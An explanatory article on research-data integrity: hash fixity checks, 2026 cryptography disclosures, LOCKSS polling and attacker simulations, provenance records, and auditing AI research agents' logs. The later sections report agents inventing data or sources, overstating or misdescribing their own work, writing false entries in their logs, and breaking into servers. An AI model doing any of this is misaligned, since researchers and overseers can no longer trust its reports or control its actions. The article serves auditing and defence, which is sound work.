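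Software Heritage, an archive of source code, puts a hash of the content in each identifier, whereas a DOI is an arbitrary label that a publisher can point at a different file. A folder's identifier contains a hash of the names and hashes of the items in it, so one identifier covers a whole project. A reader with a copy of the project can check it by recomputing the identifier, without asking anyone. The weak point is SHA-1, which the identifiers use for compatibility with Git, the most common version-control software. Software Heritage also stores SHA-256 and other hashes of each file, which would reveal two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

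### What repositories compute and recheck

Scientific repositories mostly still use MD5. Zenodo shows an MD5 hash beside each file and promises regular rechecks in its policies, but gives no schedule. Figshare also publishes MD5 hashes. Dataverse uses MD5 unless the institution running it selects a SHA hash. The Open Science Framework lists both MD5 and SHA-256 for every version of a file. The European Nucleotide Archive, which holds DNA sequences, asks submitters for an MD5 hash of each file and recomputes it on arrival, which catches files damaged during upload.

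MD5 is adequate for finding disk errors, and an intruder cannot alter a file so that it still matches its existing MD5 hash. However, a depositor can prepare two different files with the same MD5 hash and later swap one for the other. Adding SHA-256 would prevent this with very little extra computation. The more serious problem is that the hash usually appears on the same website as the file, where the same staff and administrator accounts control both. Readers can protect themselves by saving the hash when they download a dataset, and a repository could publish the root of a hash tree every day in a log run by someone else.

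Some fixity checks never read the file they are supposed to verify. Many storage systems keep the checksum from the upload and return it on request. A program that only compares this stored value with the repository's database will miss any damage since the upload. A useful check has to read the bytes that a reader would receive.

### How many files to check

Reading everything takes time, so an archive may prefer to test a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the blocks in a very large collection has changed and an auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one changed block is

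$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of a dataset's blocks have been altered, checking 460 randomly chosen blocks will find at least one altered block with probability $1 - 0.99^{460} \approx 0.99$. Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues used this example in 2007 in a method for checking whether a cloud company still holds a customer's data. The formula does not include the total number of blocks, so 460 checks work as well for a petabyte as for a gigabyte.

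Sampling is unlikely to catch a small change. If someone has altered one file in a million, the same 460 checks have about a one in 2,200 chance of finding it. In an archive of a million files, an auditor would have to check 990,000 to have a 99% chance of finding the altered one. Checking a different 460 files every night would take up to six years to find it.

Sampling is therefore suited to detecting damage from failing disks and from careless agents that rewrite thousands of files. But a person who wants to change one conclusion needs to alter only one table, and finding that change requires rehashing every file.

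A full rehash is practical even for a large dataset. Suppose a petabyte ($10^{15}$ bytes) is stored on fifty 20-terabyte hard drives, each of which reads 250 megabytes per second. Reading a whole drive takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, and all fifty can work at once. If the drives are also serving readers and can spare only a tenth of their speed, the job takes about nine days. A modern processor core computes SHA-256 at roughly two gigabytes per second, so the hashing takes about 140 core-hours, which costs less than $10 to rent.

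Reading the data can take far more time and money. Four tape drives, each running at 400 megabytes per second, would need about a week to read a petabyte. A cloud provider that charges one cent per gigabyte to retrieve rarely used data would bill $10,000 for each pass. An archive with such a contract might rehash everything once a year and its most cited datasets every month.

### The 2026 cryptography findings

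Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately used AI to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name an algorithm. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

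It matters a great deal to archives whether the weakness is in hashes or in signatures, and the public evidence points to signatures. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had published advice asking operators to list the algorithms they use for key exchange, signatures and certificates. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) noticed that the algorithms the NSA singled out include the most common elliptic curves, P-256 and Ed25519, which use 256-bit numbers. Valsorda concluded that these are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA, an older method, and the larger curve P-384 might remain usable for a while.

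This is an inference from a list of algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe any of the algorithms as broken, and that none had been approved for national security systems. The NSA may just have repeated its existing policy. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the advice as Valsorda does, but he relies on Valsorda's analysis, so his reading is not independent support.

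*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, first told people to assume that the problem covered RSA as well as elliptic curves. He then backed off and recommended the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

The announcements mention no weakness in SHA-256. The remedy also suggests that hashes are not the problem. The companies and the government want a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods for signatures and key exchange that should withstand quantum computers, but replacing a signature method would not repair a broken hash. NIST (2026) remains confident in the newer standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI state that their findings do not affect those standards.

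Earlier results are consistent with this. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Aumasson (2026) notes in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the AES attack reached seven of the cipher's ten rounds, and considers it no threat to the full version. SHA-256 is more like AES than like a signature method, since it and AES both scramble data over many rounds and have little algebraic structure to exploit. In October, Valsorda's *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (2026) called SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, "still fine", though this was before the December disclosures.

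A Chinese news report by 南 (2026), *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试*, quotes an executive at the security company Tenable who saw no public evidence that AI speeds up a brute-force search against SHA-256. The executive estimated that a quantum computer making a trillion attempts per second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe to find a file matching a known hash. This estimate covers only guessing, so it can't rule out a new mathematical shortcut like those that broke MD5 and SHA-1.

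If Valsorda is right, the outside anchors that depend on signatures are the most exposed parts of an archive's defences. The Certificate Transparency standard lets logs sign with P-256 or RSA, and Sigstore's tools create P-256 keys by default.

| Defence | What it depends on | Effect if someone can forge 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hashes and hash trees | The hash | None |
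| A root printed in a paper or newspaper | The hash and the printed copies | None |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The authority's signature | A forger could backdate a record if the authority uses such a curve |
| Public log | The hash and the operator's signature | A forger could sign a false root, but it would conflict with roots that monitors kept |
| File signed at the instrument | The instrument's signature | A forger could sign an altered file |

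Old signatures are at risk too. Once an attack on the signature method becomes practical, a forger can produce a timestamp dated 2020 that a reader cannot tell from a real one. Before that happens, an archive can put its existing signatures and timestamps into a hash tree and get a new timestamp on the root from an authority that uses a stronger method. The new timestamp proves that the old signatures and timestamps existed before anyone could forge them.

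*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the older signature methods. Matishak and Martin report a 2031 deadline for signatures in the US government's most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, which suggests that an archive should not wait until 2031. The security of SLH-DSA, one suitable replacement, depends only on the strength of a hash function. Its signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, but the difference hardly matters for an archive that signs one root a day.

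### Moving to a new hash

Renewing timestamps requires only the old timestamps and a list of hashes. Replacing the hash itself means reading every file again. RFC 4998, a 2007 standard for long-term archives, describes both procedures. An archive that moves from MD5 to SHA-256 would:

1. read each file and check it against its MD5 hash,
2. compute the SHA-256 hash during the same reading, so that nobody can change the file between the two steps,
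3. set aside any file that fails the MD5 check, because a new hash would make the damage look official,
4. build a hash tree that covers each file's old and new hash together, and have an outside service timestamp the root, and
5. keep the old hashes, since published papers may cite them.

Rehashing a petabyte on hard drives with a stronger algorithm takes about as long as one full fixity check. The archive should do this while the old hash is still sound. MD5 has been open to collisions since 2004, so rehashing files deposited after that cannot prove that they are the ones reviewers saw, though it does prevent any further swap. Most files deposited before 2004 are safe, because matching them would take a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash as the existing one.

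Archives may next move to SHA-3, which NIST adopted in 2015 as an alternative with a different internal design, so a flaw in SHA-256 would probably not affect it. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (2026) announced a draft revision of several variants, including ParallelHash, which divides a large file into blocks and hashes them in parallel. An archive that stores the algorithm's name beside each hash, as Zenodo does with its "md5:" prefix, can add a second algorithm without redesigning its database.

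## Independent copies that check one another

If whoever changed a file could also change every stored hash of it, the remaining evidence is in copies that other people made earlier. Comparing two copies can reveal that one has changed, but not which. With three or more copies under separate control, the one that differs from the rest is probably the altered one, and its owner can repair it from the others.

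Suppose seven libraries hold the river table. Six copies give 4.2 micrograms per litre and one gives 2.4. To make 2.4 the majority value, someone would have to alter at least three more copies, each under a different administrator. Comparing the copies would not reveal whether the laboratory had invented the 4.2 before the libraries received it.

Paper libraries worked this way without anyone designing it. The US government used to send its printed documents to more than 1,000 libraries, and it had to write to the librarians and ask if it wanted to withdraw one, as Vicky Reich and David Rosenthal describe in their *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025). In 1998 they began a program at Stanford, LOCKSS (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), to do the same for online journals. Each library runs an inexpensive computer, a LOCKSS box, that collects the journals the library subscribes to from the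 publishers' websites. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* explains that the boxes compare their copies with one another and that the network has no master list of hashes.

### How a poll works

Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, describe the method the boxes use. Each poll covers one unit of content, usually a year of a journal. With the settings in the paper, a poll runs as follows:

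1. About every three months, at a random moment, a library's box picks 20 others at random from its list of boxes it has recently dealt with, and invites them to vote.
2. Each box that is free replies with a random number, the challenge. The caller does a long calculation that depends on the challenge and sends back proof that it did the work.
3. The voter checks the proof and nominates ten boxes from its own list for later polls. It then hashes its copy together with fresh values derived from the challenge. It can't reuse an old hash, so it has to read the whole copy again.
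4. The caller hashes its own copy with the same values and compares the result with each vote.

If all 20 boxes vote, there are three possible outcomes:

| Votes that match the caller's copy | What the caller does |
|---|---|
| 17 to 20 | Keeps its copy and waits for the next poll |
| 0 to 3 | Treats its copy as damaged, fetches a new one from a voter that disagreed, and counts again |
| 4 to 16 | Raises an alarm so that librarians can compare the copies |

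If a poll receives fewer than ten valid votes, the caller makes no decision about its copy and calls another poll. When it fetches a repair, it checks that the new copy matches the sending box's vote. A box sends repairs only to libraries whose copies matched its own in an earlier poll, so nobody can use the system to obtain a journal they never had.

The alarm after a close vote is important for detecting tampering. Random disk damage usually affects one copy at a time, so the damaged box loses the vote by a wide margin. A close vote is rare unless many copies have changed in the same way.

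### Why it is slow and costly

The calculations in steps 2 and 3 serve only to take time, which deters people from flooding the network with sham polls or thousands of invented members. If hashing a copy takes two minutes, the caller spends about 17 minutes of computing on each voter, and each voter spends about 13. A poll with 20 voters takes the caller about six hours. Maniatis and colleagues chose calculations that depend on the speed of a computer's memory because it varies less between machines than processor speed does.

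The slow polling schedule also protects the copies. An attacker who works through the voting system can change a library's copy only during a poll that the library has called, and can't use more computing power to make the library call polls more often.

Each box also keeps changing the list from which it picks voters. After a successful poll, it drops the boxes whose votes decided the result. It adds nominated boxes only after they have cast a correct vote that did not count toward the result. It also adds some boxes from institutions its librarians know. An attacker therefore can't build up a good reputation with little effort and use it once.

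### A patient attacker in simulation

Maniatis and colleagues simulated an attacker who wanted to replace one year of a journal in a network of 1,000 boxes without raising an alarm. The attacker had unlimited computing power and began by taking over between 1% and 40% of the boxes. For up to 20 years, these boxes voted honestly but nominated only one another, gradually filling other libraries' lists. Then, for up to ten years, they voted for the false version whenever they could win by a wide margin and voted honestly otherwise.

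In a poll with 20 voters, the attacker needs at least 17 to win. If 34% of the boxes on a library's list belong to the attacker, a random sample includes that many about once in 260,000 polls. At 50%, it happens about once in 780 polls, which is why the attacker spends years filling the lists. Low turnout also helps the attacker. When only ten boxes vote, seven are enough to win, and at 34% a random sample of ten includes that many about once in 45 polls.

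Attackers who started with 20% of the boxes came to fill 40% to 55% of the other libraries' lists during the waiting period. This helped them less than one might expect, because a library with a false copy keeps voting for it in every poll, including polls where the attacker would rather stay hidden, and those votes can set off an alarm. The library may also lose its own next poll and get the true version back.

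The researchers called the damage irrecoverable once more than half of all copies, including the attacker's own, were false. When boxes took up to 10% of their lists from institutions they knew, no attacker with 34% of the boxes or fewer caused irrecoverable damage. Attackers with more than 34% succeeded in at most 12% of runs. When boxes took only up to 4% of their lists from institutions they knew, irrecoverable damage became possible once the attacker had a little over 23% of the boxes. When the attacker had 34%, an attack lasting more than a year raised a reader's chance of finding a false copy by at most 2.7 percentage points. That chance was already about one in three because the attacker held a third of the copies from the start.

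These results cover only an attacker who breaks into boxes once, at the beginning, and then has to rely on the voting. The researchers did not simulate an attacker who keeps breaking into more boxes year after year.

### What automated attackers change

The simulation assumed that different groups would write their own versions of the LOCKSS software, so that one security flaw would expose only some of the boxes. But in the *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture*, Rosenthal reports that Stanford did most of the programming and that the boxes ended up with a single version. An attacker who finds a serious flaw in it might therefore take over nearly all the boxes, and the voting can't help once one attacker controls most of them. AI agents can break into systems quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers within four days of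 reaching the internet.

CLOCKSS, a network in which 12 research libraries hold copies of publishers' journals and books, faces this risk. In its threat assessment, written around 2014, CLOCKSS acknowledged that it has central control, unlike the network in the simulations. Its boxes automatically installed security updates to the LOCKSS software within 24 hours, which closed holes quickly but would also have spread a malicious update quickly. The boxes checked each update's signature, but the person who built the software could insert harmful code before signing it. CLOCKSS saw no obvious way to prevent this, although anyone who later compared the release with its source code would see the difference.

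Other precautions limit what one person can do. Staff at each host library can change only their own box, and the central team had given up administrator access to seven of the 11 boxes outside Stanford. The polls should find and repair an attacker's changes unless the attacker controls a majority of the boxes.

The computing effort needed to vote is a weaker barrier to attackers now than it was in 2003. In another of the simulations, an attacker with about 60 machines, which are cheap to rent today, sent out so many sham polls that honest ones could not get enough voters. The boxes raised an alarm after nine months, well before ordinary disk damage had built up. The results for the patient attacker don't depend on the effort needed to vote, because that attacker already had unlimited computing power.

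CLOCKSS doesn't use the defences against invented members. It says that certificates at both ends of each connection keep strangers out. Maniatis and colleagues had avoided secret keys that last for years because they thought such keys tend to leak. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect the signature method behind these certificates, an attacker might be able to pose as a member or sign a false update. The vote would be unaffected because it relies on hashes.

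People also have to investigate alarms. In the simulations, an attacker with only a few boxes took about six months to cause a first false alarm. An automated attacker could keep causing false alarms until librarians stopped paying attention, and then start changing content. CLOCKSS already lists overloading its human monitors with information as a major risk.

### Archives of the published record

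CLOCKSS holds 64 million journal articles and 571,545 books from 829 publishers. At the time of the threat assessment, each of the 12 boxes called a poll on each unit about every 100 days, so a box compared its copy of any given unit with others roughly every eight days. The chemistry journal *Heterocycles* closed in 2023 after 50 years and vanished from its publisher's website. In June 2024, Edinburgh and Stanford put all 106 volumes online from their CLOCKSS copies.

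Portico, another preservation service for scholarly publishing, held more than 96 million articles and 1.6 million e-books in 2022, according to NISO's *Portico Passes Important Participation Milestone* (2022). The two archives overlap, so their totals can't be added. The Internet Archive saves public web pages of every kind, and Reich and Rosenthal expected it to reach a trillion by 2026. Because it is a single organisation, its copies are independent of the publishers but not of each other.

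Coverage is uneven even for journals that several archives hold. The ISSN Portal, which shows what participating archives report, lists one monthly journal for which both Portico and the Library of Congress lack the first issue of volume 7. The Library of Congress also lacks many other issues. China's national preservation program has that first issue but lacks the tenth issue of every volume it holds. A reader could probably assemble a full run from these archives, but some issues would have too few copies for a meaningful vote.

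CLOCKSS also has a gap in its protection against tampering. According to its *Preserving Scholarship for Future Generations*, nobody can read the archived copies until a "trigger" event, such as a journal disappearing. If a publisher silently replaces a figure in an article that is still online, 12 libraries may still hold the old figure, but a suspicious reader cannot look at it. The polls won't reveal the replacement either, because they compare the archived copies with each other and not with the publisher's current page.

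### Volunteer copies of US federal data

Since early 2025, volunteers have copied US government datasets that they feared agencies would remove or alter. Data Rescue Project's *A Year in Data Rescue* reports that more than 900 volunteers helped copy more than 2,500 datasets from over 90 agencies. Many of the copies went to DataLumos, a public repository at the social science archive ICPSR. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab copied the federal catalogue Data.gov, with more than 311,000 datasets (*The Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School Announces Launch of Data.gov*, 2025).

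These copies have served as both evidence and replacements. Freilich and Kesselheim depended on archived copies to find the relabelled columns in health data. The University at Buffalo Libraries' guide *Government Information Data Rescue* lists a copy of the CDC's public datasets as they stood on 28 January 2025, before most of the edits Freilich and Kesselheim found. According to *Data Rescue as a Social Movement* (2026), two groups used rescued files in 2026 to rebuild HIFLD, a federal mapping portal that emergency planners had relied on.

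Nobody knows how complete the rescue is. The Data Rescue Project says it is impossible to determine how many datasets have been removed since January 2025. The CDC copy leaves out corrupt files and anything that was not public. The Data Rescue Project's *April 2026 Happenings and March Recap* (2026) notes that the work had slowed by spring 2026. The project is planning for long-term access and for the possibility that it will one day close.

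Volunteers made these copies mainly to keep the data available and did not set up polls to compare them. If a rescued table differs from the agency's current one, a reader with only those two files can't tell whether the agency or the volunteer changed it. Copies that separate groups made at about the same time would settle most such cases. Federal documents are better protected than federal datasets in this respect, because a group of libraries has run a LOCKSS network for them since 2008.

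### Very large datasets

Harvard's copy of Data.gov takes up 17.9 terabytes, an average of less than 60 megabytes per dataset. It can't contain many of the large satellite, climate or genome collections, some of which are thousands of times bigger. By September 2025, the Data Rescue Project had counted hundreds of terabytes of data mirrored across its partners' work (Data Rescue Project, 2025), but that is still less than one large scientific archive holds. Ithaka S+R's *Preserving At-Risk Public Data* also notes that federal contracts for storing data can end, a risk that is most common for climate data.

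APTrust, a preservation service for universities, held 605.9 terabytes for 12 of its members in April 2026, according to its *What Our Community Has Built* (2026). A single one-petabyte dataset would more than double that total. Keeping a copy in each of 12 libraries, as CLOCKSS does with journals, would take about 600 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

A cheaper arrangement is to keep two or three full copies and have many more institutions store only the hashes, which take up 32 megabytes for a million files. These institutions could still outvote someone who had changed both a file and its hash at the main archive. Only the full copies could be used to restore the file, so they would need separate administrators, and preferably separate storage companies.

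### Copies that synchronise

Several copies do not protect against tampering if a change to one automatically reaches the others. If an agent changes 4.2 to 2.4 in a folder that synchronises with three data centres, all three copies may contain 2.4 within minutes, and comparing them would not reveal the change. APTrust stores its files in three regions of one cloud provider, which protects them well against a fire or flood. How well this protects them against tampering depends on whether any one account can write to all three regions.

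Each LOCKSS box collects its own copy and accepts a replacement only after losing a poll that it called itself, so the copies do not synchronise instantly. CLOCKSS also has several machines collect each publication separately so that they can find collection errors. Its preservation software contains no code for overwriting or deleting stored files, which prevents a bug from erasing them.

This answers only part of the objection, because repairs also synchronise the copies, though slowly. A box with the last true copy would replace it if 17 of 20 voters had the same false one. The boxes would also agree on a false version if the publisher had changed the article before any library collected it. A small laboratory can get some of the same protection by keeping one copy under a separate account and updating it only once a month, after someone has read the list of changed files.

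### Corrections that look like tampering

Suppose instead that 2.4 was a typing error, and one library replaces it with the correct 4.2. Its box loses the next poll by a wide margin and restores the error. If half the libraries make the correction, their polls become inconclusive and alert librarians across the network. The software cannot distinguish a correction from an attack because the votes contain only hashes.

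The remedy is to add the corrected table as a new version and leave the old one in place. The laboratory would sign a notice that gives the hashes of both versions and explains what was wrong. Libraries could then preserve and check each version separately, and a librarian who noticed that they differ could look up the reason. The signature shows who issued the correction, but someone still has to judge whether the explanation is convincing, especially if the signing account belongs to an agent.

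Harmless differences cause the same difficulty. Journal publishers add advertisements and download counts to their web pages and put watermarks in PDFs, so two libraries that collect the same article receive slightly different files. The LOCKSS team had to filter out these elements before comparing copies, and Rosenthal describes keeping the filters accurate as a continual task. A filter that removes too little causes false mismatches between boxes, and one that removes too much can hide a real edit. Plain data tables avoid most of this problem because every library can download the same bytes.

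## Provenance records and activity logs

If one library's copy of the river table gives 4.2 and another's gives 2.4, comparing them won't show who changed the value or at which step. A provenance record can show both, if someone kept one. Downloaded datasets often come without one, which is why Gyevnár and colleagues' audit had to rely on outside evidence such as citing papers.

### The history of one small table

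W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) sets out PROV, the standard vocabulary for provenance records. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The term "agent" covers people, organisations and any running software, not only AI.

Suppose a research agent cleans the pesticide readings and merges them with a list of sites, and a scientist then plots the result. In PROV's own notation, with the AI agent under the name "assistant", the record could look like this:

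```
entity(readings)
entity(sites)
entity(cleaned)
entity(merged)
entity(plot)

activity(clean)
activity(merge)
activity(draw)

agent(scientist, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(assistant, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, scientist)

used(clean, readings)
wasGeneratedBy(cleaned, clean)
wasAssociatedWith(clean, assistant)

used(merge, cleaned)
used(merge, sites)
wasGeneratedBy(merged, merge)
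wasAssociatedWith(merge, assistant)

used(draw, merged)
wasGeneratedBy(plot, draw)
wasAssociatedWith(draw, scientist)
```

A reader who sees 2.4 in the plot can trace it back to the merged table, and from there to the cleaned table and the site list. If the cleaned table already has 2.4 and the original readings have 4.2, the value changed during cleaning, which the assistant did. The "actedOnBehalfOf" line records that the assistant was acting for the scientist, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome under PROV's definition of delegation.

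This record is valid, but it doesn't describe what the cleaning did, and "cleaned" is only a name, which someone could later attach to a different file. PROV doesn't require more detail, but it allows extra attributes, so a laboratory can add each file's hash. The laboratory can also name the cleaning script as the activity's "plan", PROV's term for the steps an agent intended to follow.

### Where the record is kept

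RO-Crate is a format for packaging a dataset with its description. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* describes bundles of spreadsheets, code and figures, with notes on how they relate, such as which script used which table. The notes are in a text file called ro-crate-metadata.json, which can also list the software and equipment used to create each file, according to the *RO-Crate Metadata Specification 1.1.2*.

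An RO-Crate can describe each run of a program as a "CreateAction". For the cleaning step, its "object" would be the original readings, its "result" the cleaned table and its "agent" the assistant. *Metadata examples*, from the manual for the scientific workflow system COMPSs, adds start and end times, the operating system and the computer's settings. These details help someone repeat the run on a different machine to rule out a hardware error.

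DataLad, which builds on the version-control program Git, keeps the record in the data's version history. A scientist runs the cleaning script through DataLad, which saves the changed files together with the exact command and the inputs and outputs the scientist listed. Another command repeats the step, and if the new output differs, the difference appears in the history. DataLad doesn't track which files the script reads, so any input the scientist forgot to list will be missing from the record.

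In Git, the name on each commit comes from a setting that the user can edit, and someone with enough access can rewrite old commits. Rewriting a commit changes the identifiers of all later ones, so anyone who recorded one of those identifiers beforehand can detect the change.

### Recording what an AI agent did

Ordinary workflow records don't include the prompt an AI agent gave its model or the response it acted on. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to include both. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent and adds activities for each tool use and model call. It also adds entities for the prompt, the response and the model's details, such as its provider and settings.

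Programmers add code that keeps this record, so the agent does not write it. A short line of code on each tool captures its inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs, and a wrapper around calls to the model saves the prompt and the reply.

Souza and colleagues applied provenance records to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effect of several possible settings, a program scores them, and an AI agent chooses one. Each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can affect all the layers above it. An engineer who notices a strange choice at layer 2 can use the record to retrieve the prompt and the agent's reply, then list every later decision that depended on that choice.

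The preliminary evaluation demonstrated five such queries on a workflow that imitated the real one, because the live link to the printer's sensors was unfinished. It did not measure whether engineers find more errors with the record than without it.

### A log is testimony

The assistant could change 4.2 to 2.4 during cleaning and describe the step as "removed duplicate rows", and the record would still be valid PROV. This is a practical concern, since Kimi invented a literature comparison as the source of its numbers and some of OpenAI's agents put false commands in their own logs. Readers should give a log written by the party it describes about as much weight as a researcher's own assurance.

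In PROV, a "bundle" is a named set of provenance statements, and a second record can list who wrote the bundle and when. W3C included bundles because people deciding whether to trust something may need to know where its provenance came from. However, a bundle can't confirm that whoever wrote it was honest.

The log is safer if the platform that runs the agent keeps it under an account the agent cannot write to. PROV-AGENT provides some of this protection, because its record of a tool's inputs doesn't depend on what the agent later writes about them. But the code that records the inputs is part of the tool's program, so an agent that can edit the program could presumably remove it. An agent with a general command line could also change the table without using the tools marked for recording.

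A platform can also sign each entry to expose later edits, but, as with CT scans, a false entry can have a valid signature.

Append-only storage makes it harder to remove or rewrite entries afterwards. One method is to chain the entries with hashes, as Haber and Stornetta did with timestamps. If $e_i$ is the *i*-th entry and $H$ is the hash function, the platform computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

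so each value depends on every entry so far. If someone edits entry 40 of 800, all the values from $h_{40}$ to $h_{800}$ change. As with any stored hash, this exposes the edit only if an outsider already holds one of those values, so the platform needs to send its latest value to a timestamping service or public log every few minutes during the run. If it waits until the end, someone could write all 800 entries in one sitting.

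These precautions protect the log, and re-running the recorded steps tests whether its contents are true. If the log contains the cleaning script and the hashes of its input and output, a reader can run the script on the original readings and compare the result with the output hash. The assistant's entry "removed duplicate rows" would fail this test, because removing duplicates does not turn 4.2 into 2.4. The altered data would pass only if the script contained the change, where a reader could see it, or if the original readings were already false.

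Re-execution works best for ordinary code. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so rerunning the script an agent wrote makes more sense than asking the agent to write it again. Even ordinary code can give slightly different numbers on different hardware or with different random seeds (the starting values for a program's random numbers).

Few research systems have enough public material for outsiders to reproduce a run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems, most of them built on language models, and found that 83% had public code but only 38% had public versions of the random seeds or trace logs needed to reproduce a run.

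### Auditing with and without the logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much logs help an auditor. They first gave machine-learning tasks to two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one experiment, they secretly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more. It had used a small part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory also created its own dataset in one run. Its log recorded the reason, to speed up training or prototyping, but its paper left this out.

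They then had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of flaw. For each kind, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

| Flaw | Sensitivity, paper alone | Sensitivity, with logs and code | False-positive rate, paper alone | False-positive rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
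| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misusing performance measures | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30% |

The auditor's judgments were correct 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it had the logs and code. The comparison doesn't separate the logs from the code, so either could account for most of the gain.

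Studies like this often summarise their results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With logs and code, the auditor flagged about 78 of every 100 flawed projects and 30 of every 100 sound ones. When half the projects are flawed, that gives a precision of 72% and an F1 score of 0.75, up from 0.48 with the paper alone. Flagging every project would score 0.67, only 0.08 lower. In a journal where one submission in ten had a given flaw, fewer than a quarter of this auditor's flags would be right.

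People labelled the projects by hand, but some flaws were too rare to study, so Luo and colleagues planted them. To create cases of leaked test data, for example, they changed the code and then edited the logs to match, so the auditor had logs that accurately recorded the flaw. An agent or author who wanted to hide the flaw would not provide such logs, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss misuse that never appears in the logs.

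### Violations in nearly every run

Newer auditors do better. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two AI models. The first reads a trace log piece by piece and flags possible violations. The second checks each of these against the log and searches for any the first missed. The auditor looks for 14 types of violation, from invented results to exaggerated conclusions.

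To test RIDAR, 17 experienced AI researchers read 60 logs, averaging almost 800 steps each, and marked every violation they found. RIDAR's F1 score was 85.2%, with a precision of 87.1% and a recall of 83.3%. This can't be compared directly with Luo and colleagues' 0.75, because RIDAR had to find each violation, not just decide whether a project was flawed. RIDAR's F1 score fell to 72.5% when it also had to match the researchers on the type of violation.

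Siow and colleagues then ran RIDAR on 300 new runs that no person had labelled. It reported 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the runs (99.7%). Even a citation with the wrong year counts as a violation, so a violation does not necessarily mean that the agent invented data. In 57.6% of the findings, the agent misdescribed work it had really done or overstated its contribution. In one case, an agent wrote that the models it chose had appeared in more than 90% of repeated tests, when only one of them had. In another, it called its method the most efficient of its kind without having measured one of the rivals.

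Siow and colleagues also left some limits unenforced so that they could observe whether agents respected them. The instructions limited each run to 24 hours, but the system allowed 48, and the agents could open the folder containing the answer files for some tasks.

At a precision of 87%, between one and two of the average run's 13 findings would be false alarms, so RIDAR might well flag a run with no violations. A journal that rejected all papers with a RIDAR finding would reject nearly every paper. The individual findings are more useful, because each one points to lines in the log that a person can check.

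RIDAR can also warn an agent during a run. In 60 runs with warnings, an average of 9.4 violations remained at the end, compared with 14.9 in matching runs without warnings. The model that gave the warnings also helped count the violations, so some of the improvement may come from agents fixing only what that model detects.

### Logs that an auditor can search

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoveryAgent* that a log's organisation matters a great deal. Their research system saves a checkpoint of the conversations and results so far after every query, and keeps its code and data in Git. They compared it with Kosmos, another research system, and an ordinary coding agent after all three had done the same project on classifying stars.

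The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An AI auditor then tried to find the altered claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints and lower with the other two systems' files. With only the reports, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor presumably flagged very few when it had only the reports.

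The other systems' files often contained the evidence, but it was hard to find. The researchers changed one figure in the Kosmos report from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the true value. In the coding agent's report, the researchers deleted a warning that the same data was used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

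In this test, a claim counted as false only if the researchers had altered it, so they knew the right answer for every claim. But the score measures only whether a report matches its log. If an agent's original claim was wrong and its log contained the same mistake, the auditor would be marked correct for accepting it. Queen and colleagues also designed the checkpoints with auditing in mind, which gave their own system an advantage over the other two.

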